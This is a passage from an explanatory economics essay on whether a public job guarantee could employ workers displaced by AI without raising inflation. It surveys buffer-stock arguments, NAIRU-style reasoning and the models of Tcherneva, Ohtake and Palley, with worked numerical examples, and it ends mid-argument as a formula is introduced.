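# Can a public job guarantee absorb workers displaced by AI without causing inflation?

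## What is a job guarantee, and what does "without inflation" mean?

A job guarantee is a standing government offer of a job, at a set wage, to anyone willing and able to work. Its supporters argue that it can end unemployment without causing inflation. Most economists have doubted that any policy can do this.

Suppose ten of every hundred workers in a country are unemployed. The government can make what economists call government purchases, ordering more roads, uniforms or software from private firms and relying on them to hire more workers. Or it can hire the unemployed workers itself, which is government employment.

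The two routes differ in who chooses the workers and where the money goes. A firm that wins a public order charges a mark-up, the margin by which its price exceeds its cost of production, and picks its own recruits. It may hire the idle ten, or it may offer better pay to attract skilled workers from a rival. A government that hires directly can choose the ten. Either way, people who had no wage now have one to spend, and shops may be able to charge more. How far prices rise depends partly on slack, meaning idle labour and equipment that employers could use without bidding up their price. Both routes can also cause crowding out, the loss of private jobs or private spending because of public hiring or purchases, as when a café loses its cook to a better-paid public job.

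### Where the idea came from

The American economist Hyman Minsky, better known for his work on financial crises, called a government that makes such an offer the employer of last resort. *Minsky's Approach to Employment Policy and Poverty* (Wray, 2007) traces the proposal through Minsky's writings of the 1960s and early 1970s. At the time, Minsky was attacking President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty because he thought it tried to end poverty by changing the poor. He wanted the government to take workers as they were and fit jobs to them, and pointed to the public work schemes of the 1930s New Deal as models. He argued that only the federal government could offer an "infinitely elastic demand for labor", meaning that it would hire everyone who turned up at the set wage. The programme wage, which everyone in the job guarantee earns, would then act as a floor under private pay. Minsky held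 that without the offer the true minimum wage is zero, because a person with no job earns nothing, regardless of the legal minimum.

In 1964, after a decade in which many Americans blamed machines for stubborn unemployment, Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), described the labour market as a queue. Tax cuts and general public spending reach the people at the front first, and the government would have to raise demand so far to reach those at the back that prices would come under heavy pressure. The commission therefore proposed to start at the back as well, with public jobs for people who had lost out in the competition for existing ones. It suggested about 500,000 jobs to begin with, at a cost of roughly $2 billion, paying at least the federal minimum wage (with a possible exception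 for young people). It described the government's role as that of an employer of last resort, but the programme fell short of a guarantee because the number of jobs was capped.

The modern version dates from the 1990s. In *Full Employment AND Price Stability* (1997), the financier Warren Mosler proposed a public job paying $12,500 a year, a little above the American minimum wage of the time. Eight million such jobs would cost $100 billion a year, and Mosler estimated that savings on unemployment pay, welfare and food stamps might cover about half. The Australian economist Mitchell, working independently, described a scheme in *The Buffer Stock Employment Model and the NAIRU* (1998) in which the government hires workers as private firms shed them and loses them again as firms recover. *Government As Employer of Last Resort* (Wray, 1997), subtitled "Full Employment without Inflation", makes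 a similar case. Mosler, Mitchell and Wray belong to the school that became known as Modern Monetary Theory, whose members argue that a government issuing its own currency cannot run out of it, so inflation, rather than revenue, limits its spending.

*The Job Guarantee* (The Nation, 2011) outlines a programme for the United States. Anyone ready to work could have a job at the federal minimum wage plus benefits, with no time limit and no test of income or education. Local governments and non-profit organisations would propose projects, and the Labor Department would approve and fund them. Workers could join unions, and anyone dismissed three times within twelve months would be barred from the programme for a year. Estimated spending is 1 to 2 percent of GDP, before savings on unemployment benefits and other relief.

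### Why economists expect inflation

The standard worry starts from the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be higher when unemployment is lower. When few people are looking for work, employers raise pay to fill jobs and keep staff, then try to recover the cost by raising prices. Economists once thought a government could choose somewhat lower unemployment by accepting somewhat higher inflation.

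From the late 1960s monetarist economists, who put control of inflation at the centre of policy, argued that the menu was an illusion. As Mitchell (2024), in *Buffer stock approaches to inflation control*, summarises their case, attempts to hold unemployment down by managing demand would only make inflation accelerate. In the simplest textbook form:

inflation this year = inflation last year + b × (NAIRU − unemployment rate)

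Here b is a positive number, and the NAIRU (the non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment) is the unemployment rate below which inflation is thought to accelerate. Suppose the NAIRU is 5 percent, b is one half and inflation starts at 2 percent. If the government holds unemployment at 3 percent, inflation rises to 3 percent, then 4, then 5, and keeps rising for as long as unemployment stays there. Hiring all ten idle workers in the opening example would push unemployment far below 5 percent, so under this equation a job guarantee appears to make inflation keep rising.

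Economists disagree about why such a threshold should exist. In the monetarist account, workers at first mistake higher money wages for higher real wages and offer more labour, then withdraw that labour when they discover the mistake. Mitchell objects that people quit their jobs more often in booms, the reverse of what this account implies. He prefers an older explanation, in which workers and firms together claim more income than the economy produces, and unemployment weakens workers' bargaining power until the claims no longer exceed output. Both accounts imply that a pool of unemployed people holds prices down.

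Central banks act on that reasoning. When inflation runs too high, they raise interest rates, which reduces spending and raises unemployment. *On Price Stability with a Job Guarantee* (Mejia and Albrecht, 2025) calls this the dominant approach today. Central bankers tolerate some unemployment because they expect the alternative to be worse. The 1966 commission thought this "a very costly way to police inflation", since the country loses output and its poorest people bear the loss.

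Supporters of a job guarantee answer that people in public jobs can restrain private wages at least as well as jobless people do. Mitchell replaces the unemployment rate with the buffer employment ratio, the share of all employed people who are in job-guarantee work. The counterpart of the NAIRU is the NAIBER, the buffer employment ratio at which inflation stays steady. If all ten idle workers took public jobs and the other ninety kept theirs, the ratio would be 10 percent and measured unemployment would be zero.

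### A higher price level and continuing inflation

Much of the argument over "without inflation" depends on the difference between the price level and inflation, which people often blur in everyday speech. The price level is how much a typical basket of goods costs, and inflation is the rate at which that cost rises. Suppose a basket has cost 100 for years when a government opens a job guarantee. The table shows three possible paths for the basket's cost.

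| Year | Prices rise once, by 3% | Prices rise by 3% every year | Inflation accelerates: 3%, 4%, 5%, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 103 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 103 | 106.1 | 107.1 |
| 3 | 103 | 109.3 | 112.5 |
| 4 | 103 | 112.6 | 119.2 |

The three paths look identical after one year, so one year of data is not enough to distinguish a single step from the start of a spiral. By the fourth year they differ widely. The single step still does harm, because a pensioner on a fixed income of 100 can permanently buy about 3 percent less. But that harm does not grow, and no central bank needs to put people out of work to stop it.

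Advocates have mostly predicted a one-time rise in prices rather than continuing inflation. Mosler thought that the $12,500 wage "might result in a small one time upward adjustment in the price level", and that a higher wage would produce a larger one. He explained that workers would leave private jobs for better-paid public ones, so private output would fall while incomes rose, and firms would have to pay more to replace the leavers and keep their other workers. Minsky accepted that starting the programme could raise wages at the bottom, and some prices with them. But according to Wray, he denied that anyone had shown low unemployment to be inflationary once a country has reached it. This argument rests on a lack of evidence, and the NAIRU equation contradicts it, because in that equation inflation keeps rising for as long as unemployment stays below the NAIRU.

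### Different reasons for being out of work

Some people are always between jobs, and no policymaker would want to end that turnover. But the ten idle workers could also be out of work for other reasons, and the case for hiring them depends on the reason.

Weak demand is the simplest cause of unemployment. Customers are not buying enough, so firms have no use for people they could otherwise employ. The 1966 commission explained that unemployment falls only when output grows faster than the combined growth of output per hour and the labour force, less any fall in average working hours. For the years ahead, it expected output per hour to rise by 2.8 percent a year and the labour force by 1.9 percent, with hours shrinking slowly, so the economy had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment steady. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by 2.4 percent a year. The commission calculated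 that another 0.4 of a percentage point of annual growth would have prevented the rise in unemployment that the public was blaming on machines. What happened after the 1964 tax cuts supported this view. Unemployment fell from 5.1 to 4.0 percent in about a year and a half, and young, unskilled and Black workers gained more than their share.

In other cases jobs exist, but they are in the wrong place or require skills the unemployed lack. American coal mines shed 46 percent of their workers between 1947 and 1954, and a boom in Detroit did little for a miner in Appalachia. In 1964 unemployment ranged from 2.9 to 7.9 percent across states and from 0.5 to 10.6 percent across broad occupations. General spending is a poor remedy for this mismatch because wages start to rise where workers are scarce long before jobs reach the people who need them. The Levy Economics Institute's *The Employer of Last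 Resort*, a set of slides on Minsky's thought, lists failure to address unemployment from technological or institutional change among the faults of undirected demand. Minsky also doubted that training could close the gap, because skills go out of date while people are still learning them.

Displacement is the loss of a job because a machine or an AI system now does the work. Displaced workers usually find another job. The National Academies' *Technology and Employment* explains that new techniques reduce the labour needed for each unit of output but also cut costs and prices, which has historically allowed countries to grow richer without sacrificing employment. If a machine halves the labour needed to make a chair and the lower price doubles sales, the workshop needs as many people as before. If sales rise by only a fifth, it needs 40% fewer. A 1960s commission was confident that displaced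 workers would find other work, writing that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The blog Conversable Economist (2014) noted that this was true in the 1960s, but that economists now dispute whether it will remain true.

Displacement is lasting when no private employer will hire the worker again at an acceptable wage, even after retraining and when demand is strong. A job guarantee programme shrinks after an ordinary slump because firms hire people back, but workers whose displacement is lasting stay in it, so it becomes their permanent employer instead of a last resort. Unemployment figures alone can't distinguish the two cases; one has to see who finds work when demand picks up.

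### Three claims about prices

Writers on the job guarantee often move between three claims that call for different evidence.

The comparative claim, which is the most modest, is that hiring raises prices less than government purchases do for the same gain in employment. A rise in prices after a hiring programme does not refute it, because purchases might have raised them more. The evidence would count against it if hiring raised prices as much or more when both approaches started with the same slack and brought the same number of people into work. Comparing equal budgets would be a different test, since part of every public order pays for materials and mark-up.

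The no-inflation claim is that hiring through the programme can bring full employment without raising prices. Full employment here means that everyone who wants a job at the programme wage has one. Wray came close to this claim in 1997, writing that a true full employment policy is "not, in itself, 'inflationary'". On a strict reading, the claim is false if a programme causes even a single lasting rise in the price level, and Mosler and Minsky had already conceded that this might happen. On a looser reading, prices may rise once, but inflation does not continue. Refuting this version would take several years of higher inflation after the programme reached its full size, with no oil shock or similar cause to explain it. The word "can" also makes the claim hard to refute, because advocates can always reply that a failed programme paid too much or began with too little slack in the economy.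 The claim is worth testing only if advocates specify the wage and the conditions beforehand.

The stronger, stabilising claim is that a job guarantee makes inflation lower or steadier than it would otherwise be. Wray's 1997 paper includes a cautious form of it, that the policy "could reduce inflationary pressures under some conditions". A few calm years would prove little, so the evidence has to cover booms as well as slumps. The claim would be weaker if inflation swung as widely as in similar countries without a programme, or if governments kept raising the programme wage to match private pay. It also depends on what governments do in a boom. Mitchell accepts that the government must still restrain demand when private firms bid workers away and wages start to climb. Mejia and Albrecht argue that politicians will be reluctant to do this, in which case the programme does nothing for price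 stability.

The stabilising claim can be true even if the strict no-inflation claim is false. For example, prices might jump by 3 percent when the programme opens, and inflation might then be steadier for the next twenty years.

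## Why might hiring people raise prices less than buying goods?

People can spend the money in shops whether the government hires workers or buys goods, so supporters of the claim that hiring raises prices less have to explain why. One explanation comes from national accounting, and another from how firms set prices.

### Profits and the mark-up

Tcherneva (2012), in *Inflationary and Distributional Effects of Alternative Fiscal Policies*, builds on an accounting relation worked out by the Polish economist Michał Kalecki. Some workers make consumer goods and others make investment goods, such as machines. Workers spend all their wages on consumer goods, while the owners of firms spend none of their profits on them. Firms that make consumer goods therefore take in both groups' wages but pay only one group, so their profit equals the wages of the machine makers. Adding the profit on machines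 brings total profit up to the amount spent on investment. With a government in the economy, the relation becomes:

total profit = investment + government deficit

The price of consumer goods follows from the same bookkeeping. It is what shoppers spend in total, divided by the number of units sold, and Tcherneva writes it as a mark-up on wage costs:

price = wage cost per unit × (1 + wages earned elsewhere ÷ wages in consumer-goods firms)

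Suppose that out of 100 workers, 72 make consumer goods, 18 make machines and 10 are idle. Everyone with a job earns 1, and each of the 72 produces one unit. Shoppers spend 90 on 72 units, so the price is 1.25 and the mark-up is 25 percent.

Unemployment benefits, government orders for machines and public wages all give money to people who do not make consumer goods, so all three raise the mark-up. If the government orders enough machines to employ the ten idle workers, shoppers spend 100 on the same 72 units and the price reaches 1.39. If it hires the ten itself at a wage of 1, the price is also 1.39. Tcherneva's case for hiring therefore depends on her assumption that the programme pays less than consumer-goods firms, which in turn pay less than firms that make machines. With a programme wage of 0.6, shoppers spend 96 and the price is 1.33.

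The profit on a public order makes the deficit larger, but it affects this price only if somebody spends it on consumer goods. Tcherneva argues that firms do spend part of their profits on advertising, research and head-office staff, who then buy consumer goods. That would make orders more inflationary than the basic equation implies.

Government orders for consumer goods don't fit her argument well. If the ten idle workers make consumer goods for the government, her equation divides wages of 100 by 82 units, and the price falls to 1.22. She accepts this result and describes the mark-up under direct hiring as "higher but stable". But the equation assumes shoppers can buy the government's ten units, which is true only if the government sells them back. If it stores them or gives them away, shoppers still spend 100 on 72 units, and the price is 1.39 again.

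Like the 1966 commission, Tcherneva objects that government orders for goods may not create jobs for the people employers hire last. If they don't, the last part of the extra spending raises prices and profits. Under a job guarantee, spending stops rising once everyone who wants a job has one.

She then derives a price equation for an economy at full employment, in which private firms pay a premium over the programme wage. Writing c for the premium in consumer-goods firms and i for the premium in investment-goods firms, it can be arranged as:

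price = programme wage × [(1 + c) × consumer-goods workers + (1 + i) × investment-goods workers + programme workers] ÷ consumer goods produced

The programme wage multiplies everything in the brackets, so a 10 percent wage increase raises the price by 10 percent if nothing else changes. Tcherneva therefore suggests that governments raise the wage only occasionally, perhaps every five to ten years, and accept a single jump in prices each time. She opposes linking the wage to the price index, because wages and prices would then push each other up. Consumer goods made by programme workers count towards output, so they lower the price.

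Prices also rise in this equation if private firms pay larger premiums. Tcherneva attributes such increases to the private sector and concludes too quickly that the programme itself does not cause inflation. If workers win larger premiums because they no longer fear unemployment, the programme is part of the cause, even though the increase appears under private pay.

She also warns that the model consists of accounting identities, which hold after the event no matter what people decided. If firms in the example respond to the extra demand by taking five of the ten programme workers to make more consumer goods, shoppers spend 98 on 77 units, and the price is 1.27 instead of 1.33. The identity holds at both prices, so predicting which one will occur requires a model that includes the decisions of shoppers and firms.

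### How firms set prices in Ohtake's model

*A micro-founded comparison of fiscal policies between indirect and direct job creation* (Ohtake, 2024) provides such a model. In it, many firms each make a slightly different product, so each can raise its price without losing all its customers. The customers are people with private or public jobs, who all earn the same wage, pay the same rate of tax and spend the rest. People without jobs have no income and buy nothing.

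The model uses these symbols:

- L is the number of private workers and H the number of public workers.
- q is the number of units of each product that one worker buys, and p is its price.
- g is the number of units of each product that the government buys.
- w is the wage, τ the tax rate and N the number of products.
- m is the labour needed for one more unit, and F is each firm's overhead staff.
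- α measures how quickly a shopper's satisfaction from extra units of the same product tails off.

Shoppers divide their money so that the last dollar spent on each product brings the same satisfaction. For the utility function that Ohtake chooses, their purchases of any two products, i and j, are related by:

q(i) = q(j) − (1/α) × ln[p(i)/p(j)]

A firm that charges 1 percent more than its rivals therefore loses about 0.01/α units of sales per customer, or 0.02 units if α is 0.5.

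Each firm sells (L + H)q units to workers and g units to the government. Its profit is:

profit = [(L + H)q + g] × (p − mw) − Fw

Raising the price slightly brings in more on every unit the firm still sells, but it loses the margin on the units that shoppers no longer buy. The most profitable price is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

(p − mw)/p = α × [q + g/(L + H)]

The left side is the price minus the labour cost of one more unit, as a share of the price. It rises with the number of units sold per employed person, including those sold to the government.

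Each worker spends (1 − τ)w on N products, so q equals (1 − τ)w/(Np). Substituting this into the margin equation and solving for p gives the price:

p = (L + H)/(L + H − αg) × [mw + α(1 − τ)w/N]

Employment affects the price only through the first fraction. If the government buys nothing, g is zero and the fraction equals 1, so the price is the same however many people have jobs.

Private employment is the labour needed to make everything that workers and the government buy, plus overhead staff. Combining that with the price equation gives:

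L = N × [(1 − τ)(mH + αF) + mN(mg + F)] ÷ [α + (Nm − α)τ]

The wage does not appear in this equation. In Ohtake's model, a general wage cut does not cure unemployment, because workers' spending falls as fast as firms' costs.

Ohtake proves three main theorems from these equations, provided Nm is greater than α. First, private employment rises when the government buys more goods or hires more people, and falls when it raises taxes. Second, government purchases and taxes both reduce what each worker can afford, while public hiring never does. Third, prices rise with government purchases and fall with taxes, while public hiring leaves them unchanged if the government buys no goods and lowers them slightly if it is already buying some.

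### A worked example

This example assumes a labour force of 100, with 70 people in private jobs, 20 in public jobs and 10 out of work. N, m and w all equal 1, α is 0.5, the tax rate is 20 percent and overhead staff is 18.57. The government buys no goods at first. Ohtake's formulas then give a price of 1.40, and the table shows three ways of reaching full employment from this starting point.

| Policy | Public jobs | Private jobs | Price | Units bought per worker | Government deficit |
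|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 70 | 1.400 | 0.571 | 2.0 |
| More public hiring | 24.3 | 75.7 | 1.400 | 0.571 | 4.3 |
| Purchases of 6 units | 20 | 80 | 1.443 | 0.554 | 8.7 |
| Tax cut to 11.3% | 20 | 80 | 1.443 | 0.614 | 8.7 |

Each new public job leads to 1.33 private ones, because the public workers spend their pay and the people who serve them spend theirs. The government therefore needs to hire only about 4.3 of the ten idle workers. Private firms hire the other 5.7, and the price stays at 1.40.

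Each unit the government buys creates 1.67 private jobs, so buying 6 units also brings full employment, but the price rises by 3.1 percent. If the price had stayed the same, about 4.3 units would have been enough. The higher price reduces what households can buy, so the government has to buy more.

A small price increase shows why the two policies differ. At the start, a typical firm sells 51.4 units to 90 customers. Raising its price by 1 percent, or 0.014, would bring in an extra 0.72 on those units. But each customer would buy 0.02 fewer units, so the firm would lose 1.8 sales at a margin of 0.40 each, which is also 0.72. The gain equals the loss, so the firm has no reason to change its price. With 100 customers, both rise to 0.80, and the firm still has no reason to change its price. If the government also orders 6 units regardless of price, the gain rises to 0.88 while the loss stays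 at 0.80, so the firm raises its price.

The tax cut complicates this explanation because it raises the price exactly as much as purchases do, even though all the extra money goes to households that compare prices. In Ohtake's utility function, people who buy more of each product become less sensitive to its price, so firms can charge richer customers more. Hiring doesn't have this effect here because the customers it adds are no richer than the existing ones.

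Kalecki's profit relation also holds in the example. Because there is no investment, total profit equals the government deficit in every row. Firms earn a profit of 8.7 when the government buys goods, twice as much as when it hires people, so their owners have a clear reason to prefer purchases.

### What the result depends on

Ohtake's most important assumption is that the wage is given, so in his equations it does not rise even when the last idle worker finds a job. Because the price is proportional to the wage, any wage increase would pass through to prices in full. If full employment raised wages by 4 percent, the price under hiring would rise from 1.40 to 1.456, and the strict no-inflation claim would fail.

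Hiring could still raise prices less than buying goods does. If purchases also raised wages by 4 percent, the price under purchases would be 1.501, and the gap would remain 3.1 percent. Hiring would lose its advantage only if it raised wages by about 3.1 percent more than purchases did. That could happen in Ohtake's model economy, where public jobs pay the same as private ones, because firms would have to outbid the government to recruit its workers. Most job guarantee proposals set the programme wage lower to avoid this. The economists Sawyer and Veronese Passarella, who simulate a whole economy, reach a contrary result on hiring and prices.

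Ohtake also assumes that unemployed people buy nothing, and the finding that hiring leaves the price exactly unchanged depends on this. If each unemployed person instead receives a benefit of 0.4, half of a worker's take-home pay, and overhead staffing is set so that ten people are still out of work, the starting price is 1.38. Hiring then raises the incomes of ten poor customers rather than adding new ones, so average spending per customer rises and firms raise their margins. Reaching full employment through hiring raises the price by 1.4 percent, to 1.40, compared with 7.4 percent through purchases. So in a country with unemployment benefits, the same reasoning supports the claim that hiring raises prices less than buying goods, but not the claim that hiring leaves prices unchanged. Paying programme workers less than the private wage would reduce the increase from hiring.

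The model also assumes that the government orders a fixed quantity whatever the price. If the government instead budgeted a fixed sum for each product and bought less when the price rose, full employment in the original example would raise the price by about 1.9 percent instead of 3.1 percent. If it were as sensitive to prices as households are, the increase would disappear. Part of the case against purchases therefore depends on bad procurement, and competitive tendering would weaken it. That argument applies best to contracts that only one or two suppliers can fulfil, such as those for weapons.

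Another assumption is that each extra unit takes the same amount of labour as the last. This is plausible when firms have idle machines and space, but less so near full capacity, where firms use older equipment or pay overtime. If the labour cost of one more unit rose by 5 percent, the price under hiring would rise from 1.40 to 1.45, or 3.6 percent. Purchases would probably run into such bottlenecks sooner, because in the example they require private output to grow by 19 percent, compared with 11 percent under hiring. Automation would also change these figures, since firms would need fewer workers for each unit.

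In the model, firms hold all their profits as financial assets. In practice, owners spend some of what they earn, which adds to demand for goods. Buying goods generates more profit than hiring people, so this spending would probably widen the price gap between the two policies, as Tcherneva argues. It would also let either policy reach full employment with less public money.

The model also sets no limit on the government's budget, and deficits don't affect interest rates. But the government could hire 26.8 public workers and keep the deficit at its original 2.0 by raising the tax rate to 24.8 percent. The price would then fall to 1.376, although each worker could buy 4.3 percent less than before. So the favourable result for prices doesn't depend on a larger deficit, but without one, people who already have jobs would pay for the hiring through higher taxes. If the government bought goods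 instead, no tax rate could hold the deficit at 2.0, because with 80 people in private jobs, firms make an unspent profit of 8.7, and the deficit has to match it.

Finally, the model does not include time. Ohtake calls purchases "inflationary" because the price level is higher with them than without them. In the example, prices rise once, by 3.1 percent, and stay at that level for as long as the government keeps buying 6 units. The model cannot show whether either policy would make prices keep rising, and it does not test the stabilising claim.

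### Jobs per dollar

Buying goods might also raise prices more than hiring people does because a government has to spend more on goods to create the same number of jobs. Palley (2018), in *Government Spending and the Income-Expenditure Model*, calculates the size of this difference. He uses the standard textbook model, in which a dollar of public spending becomes someone's income, that person spends part of it, and so on in shrinking rounds. The total effect of all the rounds is called the multiplier.

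In the first round, a dollar spent on private goods pays for wages and a mark-up, while a dollar of public payroll pays only for wages. If the government pays the same wage as private firms, it directly employs (1 + mark-up) times as many people per dollar as an order would. With b for the share of extra take-home income that people spend, t for the tax rate and a for output per worker, the multipliers for total employment are:

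purchases: 1 ÷ {a × [1 − b(1 − t)]}

hiring: (1 + mark-up)/a + b(1 − t) ÷ {a × [1 − b(1 − t)]}

Suppose the mark-up is 25 percent, the tax rate is 20 percent, each worker produces one unit of output, and households spend 75 percent of extra take-home income. Spending $100 on purchases creates 100 jobs directly and another 150 through later rounds of spending, for a total of 250. Spending $100 on public wages creates 125 jobs directly and the same 150 afterwards, for a total of 275, or 10 percent more jobs per dollar.

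The gap is wider if wage earners spend more of their income than business owners do. Palley includes this difference in a second version of the model and in *The Macroeconomics of Government Spending* (2022). If workers spend all their take-home pay and owners spend half of theirs, the same 100 creates about 357 jobs through purchases and 411 through hiring. In this model, moving spending from public payrolls to private contractors reduces employment even if the total budget does not change.

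High public pay can reverse the ranking. If the government pays 30 percent more than private firms and the mark-up is 25 percent, hiring directly employs only 96 people for every 100 that the same spending would employ through an order for goods. This matters for ordinary civil-service jobs in countries where they pay well, but less for a job guarantee with a low programme wage.

Palley's multipliers only indirectly support the claim that hiring people raises prices less than buying goods. In his model, firms charge a fixed mark-up over wage costs, so neither kind of spending changes prices unless wages or productivity change. His results show that hiring requires less money for the same gain in employment, which matters for inflation if heavy spending runs into bottlenecks. But he also worries that the programme could set off a wage-price spiral, because he expects workers to want the programme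 wage to keep up with prices and private employers to want to keep their pay above it. Tcherneva hopes to avoid this spiral by not indexing the programme wage.

### Central banks and the evidence

None of these models includes a central bank. A real one would probably raise interest rates if it expected public spending to push up prices, which makes the theory difficult to test. Jørgensen and Ravn (2018), in *The Inflation Response to Government Spending Shocks*, found that American prices fell significantly and persistently after increases in government spending, while output and private consumption rose. Ohtake's theorems predict instead that purchases raise prices and reduce consumption per worker. Productivity also rose in Jørgensen and Ravn's estimates, which may explain part of the conflict, because Ohtake holds the labour needed for each unit of output constant.

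Choi and Koh (2026), in *Resolving the Fiscal Price Puzzle*, compared American metropolitan areas between 1989 and 2023 to separate the effect of spending from the response of monetary policy. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it cannot offset a federal contract that affects only one city. Choi and Koh found that federal purchases raised consumer prices in the areas that received them. When they also allowed national conditions to respond, the effect on prices was weaker or negative. The local result supports Ohtake's theorem about purchases, but it does not test whether hiring raises prices less, because Choi and Koh did not study public hiring. The ranking of purchases in their model also differs from Tcherneva's, since government consumption raises local prices more than government investment does.

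The evidence on public hiring concerns jobs and wages rather than prices. Kim, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Government Employment Shocks, Policy Coordination, and Debt Structure*, estimated how the American labour market responded to unexpected increases in federal employment, both civilian and military. Between 1960 and 1979, private employment and real wages rose and unemployment fell, as one would expect if public workers' spending creates private jobs. But the increase in real wages gives reason to doubt Ohtake's assumption of a given wage. In his model, real wages stay the same when the government hires without buying goods, and rise only slightly when it does both.

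Between 1980 and 2008 the effect on private employment reversed, with public hiring crowding out private jobs almost one for one, and unemployment barely changed. Kim and colleagues find no clear effect on private employment since late 2008. They attribute the reversal after 1980 to a Federal Reserve that fought inflation much harder, and the weak response after 2008 to the government's greater use of long-term debt. Ordinary federal recruits differ from unemployed people in a job guarantee, since many of the recruits could have found private work. But the results suggest that the 5.7 extra private jobs in the worked example depend on the central bank allowing demand to grow. If it does not, a job guarantee can still bring full employment by hiring everyone left over, but it will need many more than 4.3 extra public workers.

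## How is a fixed public wage supposed to hold prices steady?

In Ohtake's model, hiring leaves prices unchanged only because the wage stays the same when unemployment disappears. Mosler and Mitchell argue that a job guarantee would itself help restrain wages, because the government would treat labour much as some governments have treated wheat or gold.

### A store of workers

A buffer stock is a supply of a commodity that a government buys and sells to steady its price. *Financial and Monetary Issues as the Crisis Unfolds* (Galbraith, 2009) describes the usual rule, which is to buy when the market price is below the chosen level and sell when it is above. Suppose a government offers to buy any amount of wheat at $200 a tonne and to sell it at $210. Farmers sell to the government after a good harvest rather than accept less than $200 elsewhere, and millers buy from it after a bad one rather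 than pay more than $210. The price stays between the two limits, while the size of the stock rises and falls.

Mosler compares a job guarantee to the gold standard, under which a government promises to buy and sell gold at a fixed price. He argues in *Full Employment AND Price Stability* that a government, as the only issuer of its currency, can fix either a price or a quantity. At present it fixes a quantity by setting a budget and paying whatever the market charges. Mitchell (2013), in *Buffer stocks and price stability*, calls this spending on a quantity rule. A job guarantee follows a price rule instead. The government sets the wage, and its spending depends on how many people accept a job.

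Minsky expected the programme to put a floor under private pay. It is also meant to provide a kind of ceiling. Employers who need staff can recruit from it by offering a little more than the programme wage, so they have less reason to outbid each other.

A fixed public wage is better at stopping wages from falling than at stopping them from rising. A wheat store holds the price down by selling identical wheat at $210 to anyone who wants it. But a hospital that is short of nurses cannot fill its posts from a programme full of former shop assistants. It bids for other hospitals' nurses, and their pay rises while the programme wage stays the same. Sawyer (2003) makes this objection in *Employer of last resort*, arguing that buffer stocks suit uniform products and that the programme wage directly affects only the price of unskilled labour. Mosler partly concedes the point, writing that the value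 of the dollar would vary with the quality of the workers that $12,500 could hire.

A government might try to cover more occupations by paying skilled programme workers more, and a United Nations special rapporteur suggested a graded pay scale in 2023. Mitchell rejects the idea in *UN Report on employment guarantees misses the essential points about buffer stock*. He argues that several wages would weaken the price anchor, so the government would have to move more people into the programme to restrain inflation by the same amount. He would put better-paid jobs in the regular public service.

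### The size of the pool

In Mitchell's terms, inflation stays steady when the buffer employment ratio (programme workers as a share of all employed people) equals the NAIBER. Suppose a labour force of 100 has 90 people in ordinary private or public jobs, seven in the programme and three between jobs. The ratio is 7 ÷ 97, or 7.2 percent. Watts and Mitchell (2026), in *The Sustainability of Full Employment under a Job Guarantee*, point out that the NAIRU is a share of the whole labour force, including people without jobs, so it is not directly comparable with the NAIBER. The seven programme workers are 7.0 percent of the labour force.

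The NAIBER can change. Mitchell wrote in the 2013 textbook draft that a government should try to lower it through training, action against cartels and wage agreements that share productivity gains fairly. He also thought it was not worth estimating. Watts and Mitchell criticise estimates of the NAIRU for their very wide margins of error, and Mejia and Albrecht see no reason why the NAIBER would be easier to estimate. A government would probably discover that the pool was too small only when inflation began to rise.

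### One slump and one boom

The table follows the same 100 people through a slump and a boom, assuming that the NAIBER is 7.2 percent.

| Stage | Ordinary jobs | Programme jobs | Between jobs | Buffer employment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 7 | 3 | 7.2% |
| Slump | 85 | 12 | 3 | 12.4% |
| Boom | 95 | 2 | 3 | 2.1% |
| After the government cuts demand | 90 | 7 | 3 | 7.2% |

In the slump, ordinary employers dismiss five people, who join the programme. If ordinary jobs pay $1,000 a week and the programme pays $600, the five lose a total of $2,000 a week. On an unemployment benefit of $400, they would have lost $3,000. The programme therefore leaves them with more to spend in shops, and it sets a floor under wages because nobody has to work for less than $600. Mejia and Albrecht think unemployment insurance already provides the same support. On these figures the programme provides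 more of it, and it also reaches people who don't qualify for benefits or have used them up. Mosler adds that dismissals bring more capable workers into the pool, so the same wage buys better labour and firms have more reason to invest.

When demand recovers, firms hire ten people out of the programme, and public spending on wages falls by $6,000 a week without any decision by the government. Mitchell explained in 1998 why this hiring need not start a wage spiral. He described a labour market with a well-paid tier and a badly paid one. Without a job guarantee, a boom raises pay in the lower tier first. Workers in the upper tier see their lead shrink and ask for higher pay, and firms pass the cost on in prices. With a job guarantee, the government fixes pay in the lower tier, so this pressure weakens. Firms also spend less on recruitment and training, because programme workers have kept habits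 such as punctuality.

This restraint lasts only while the programme has workers whom firms want to hire. At the height of the boom only two are left, probably the two that employers find least useful. Mosler warns that further tax cuts at this point might only raise prices.

Mitchell accepts that the government must then raise taxes, cut other spending or raise interest rates until ordinary employers lay off five workers. He writes that the scheme controls inflation "in much the same way as monetarism". Under either system, policymakers stop inflation by making some people lose their jobs, but under a job guarantee these people move to jobs paying $600 a week instead of becoming unemployed. That is a large gain for them, but the fixed wage has not stopped inflation by itself.

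Mosler mentions a less painful option. The government could raise the programme wage to, say, $15,000 a year, roughly the level market wages have already reached, and rebuild the pool at that wage. Combined with tighter budgets, this would steady prices again, but at a higher level.

In the 2013 draft, Mitchell claims that a job guarantee eliminates the Phillips curve, because a government can end unemployment without raising inflation. This is true of the curve relating inflation to measured unemployment. But if a small pool of programme workers allows inflation to rise and a large one brings it down, a similar trade-off remains between inflation and the buffer employment ratio. Watts and Mitchell themselves write that inflation would depend on how employment is split between the programme and other jobs.

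Mitchell also expects a large pool to slow productivity growth, because people move from ordinary jobs into the programme and perhaps also because the private firms they leave lose the advantages of scale. His 1998 article therefore offers the further option of an incomes policy, meaning rules or agreements that limit pay rises across the economy. This could let the government keep inflation steady with fewer people in the programme.

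### Do programme workers hold wages down as well as the unemployed do?

Kalecki argued in 1943 that if full employment lasted, "the sack" would stop working as a threat, and workers would press harder for better pay and conditions. Sawyer applies a similar argument to the job guarantee. If a programme job is better than living on benefits, workers have less to fear from losing a private job, so a pool of programme workers restrains wages less than the same number of unemployed people would. He concludes that the scheme might be neither more nor less inflationary than present arrangements. He also argues that if a fixed money wage for programme workers could anchor prices, a fixed unemployment benefit or minimum wage could do the same.

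Kriesler, Halevi and Setterfield (2020), in *Political Aspects of 'Buffer Stock' Employment*, turn the worry about job loss into a formula:

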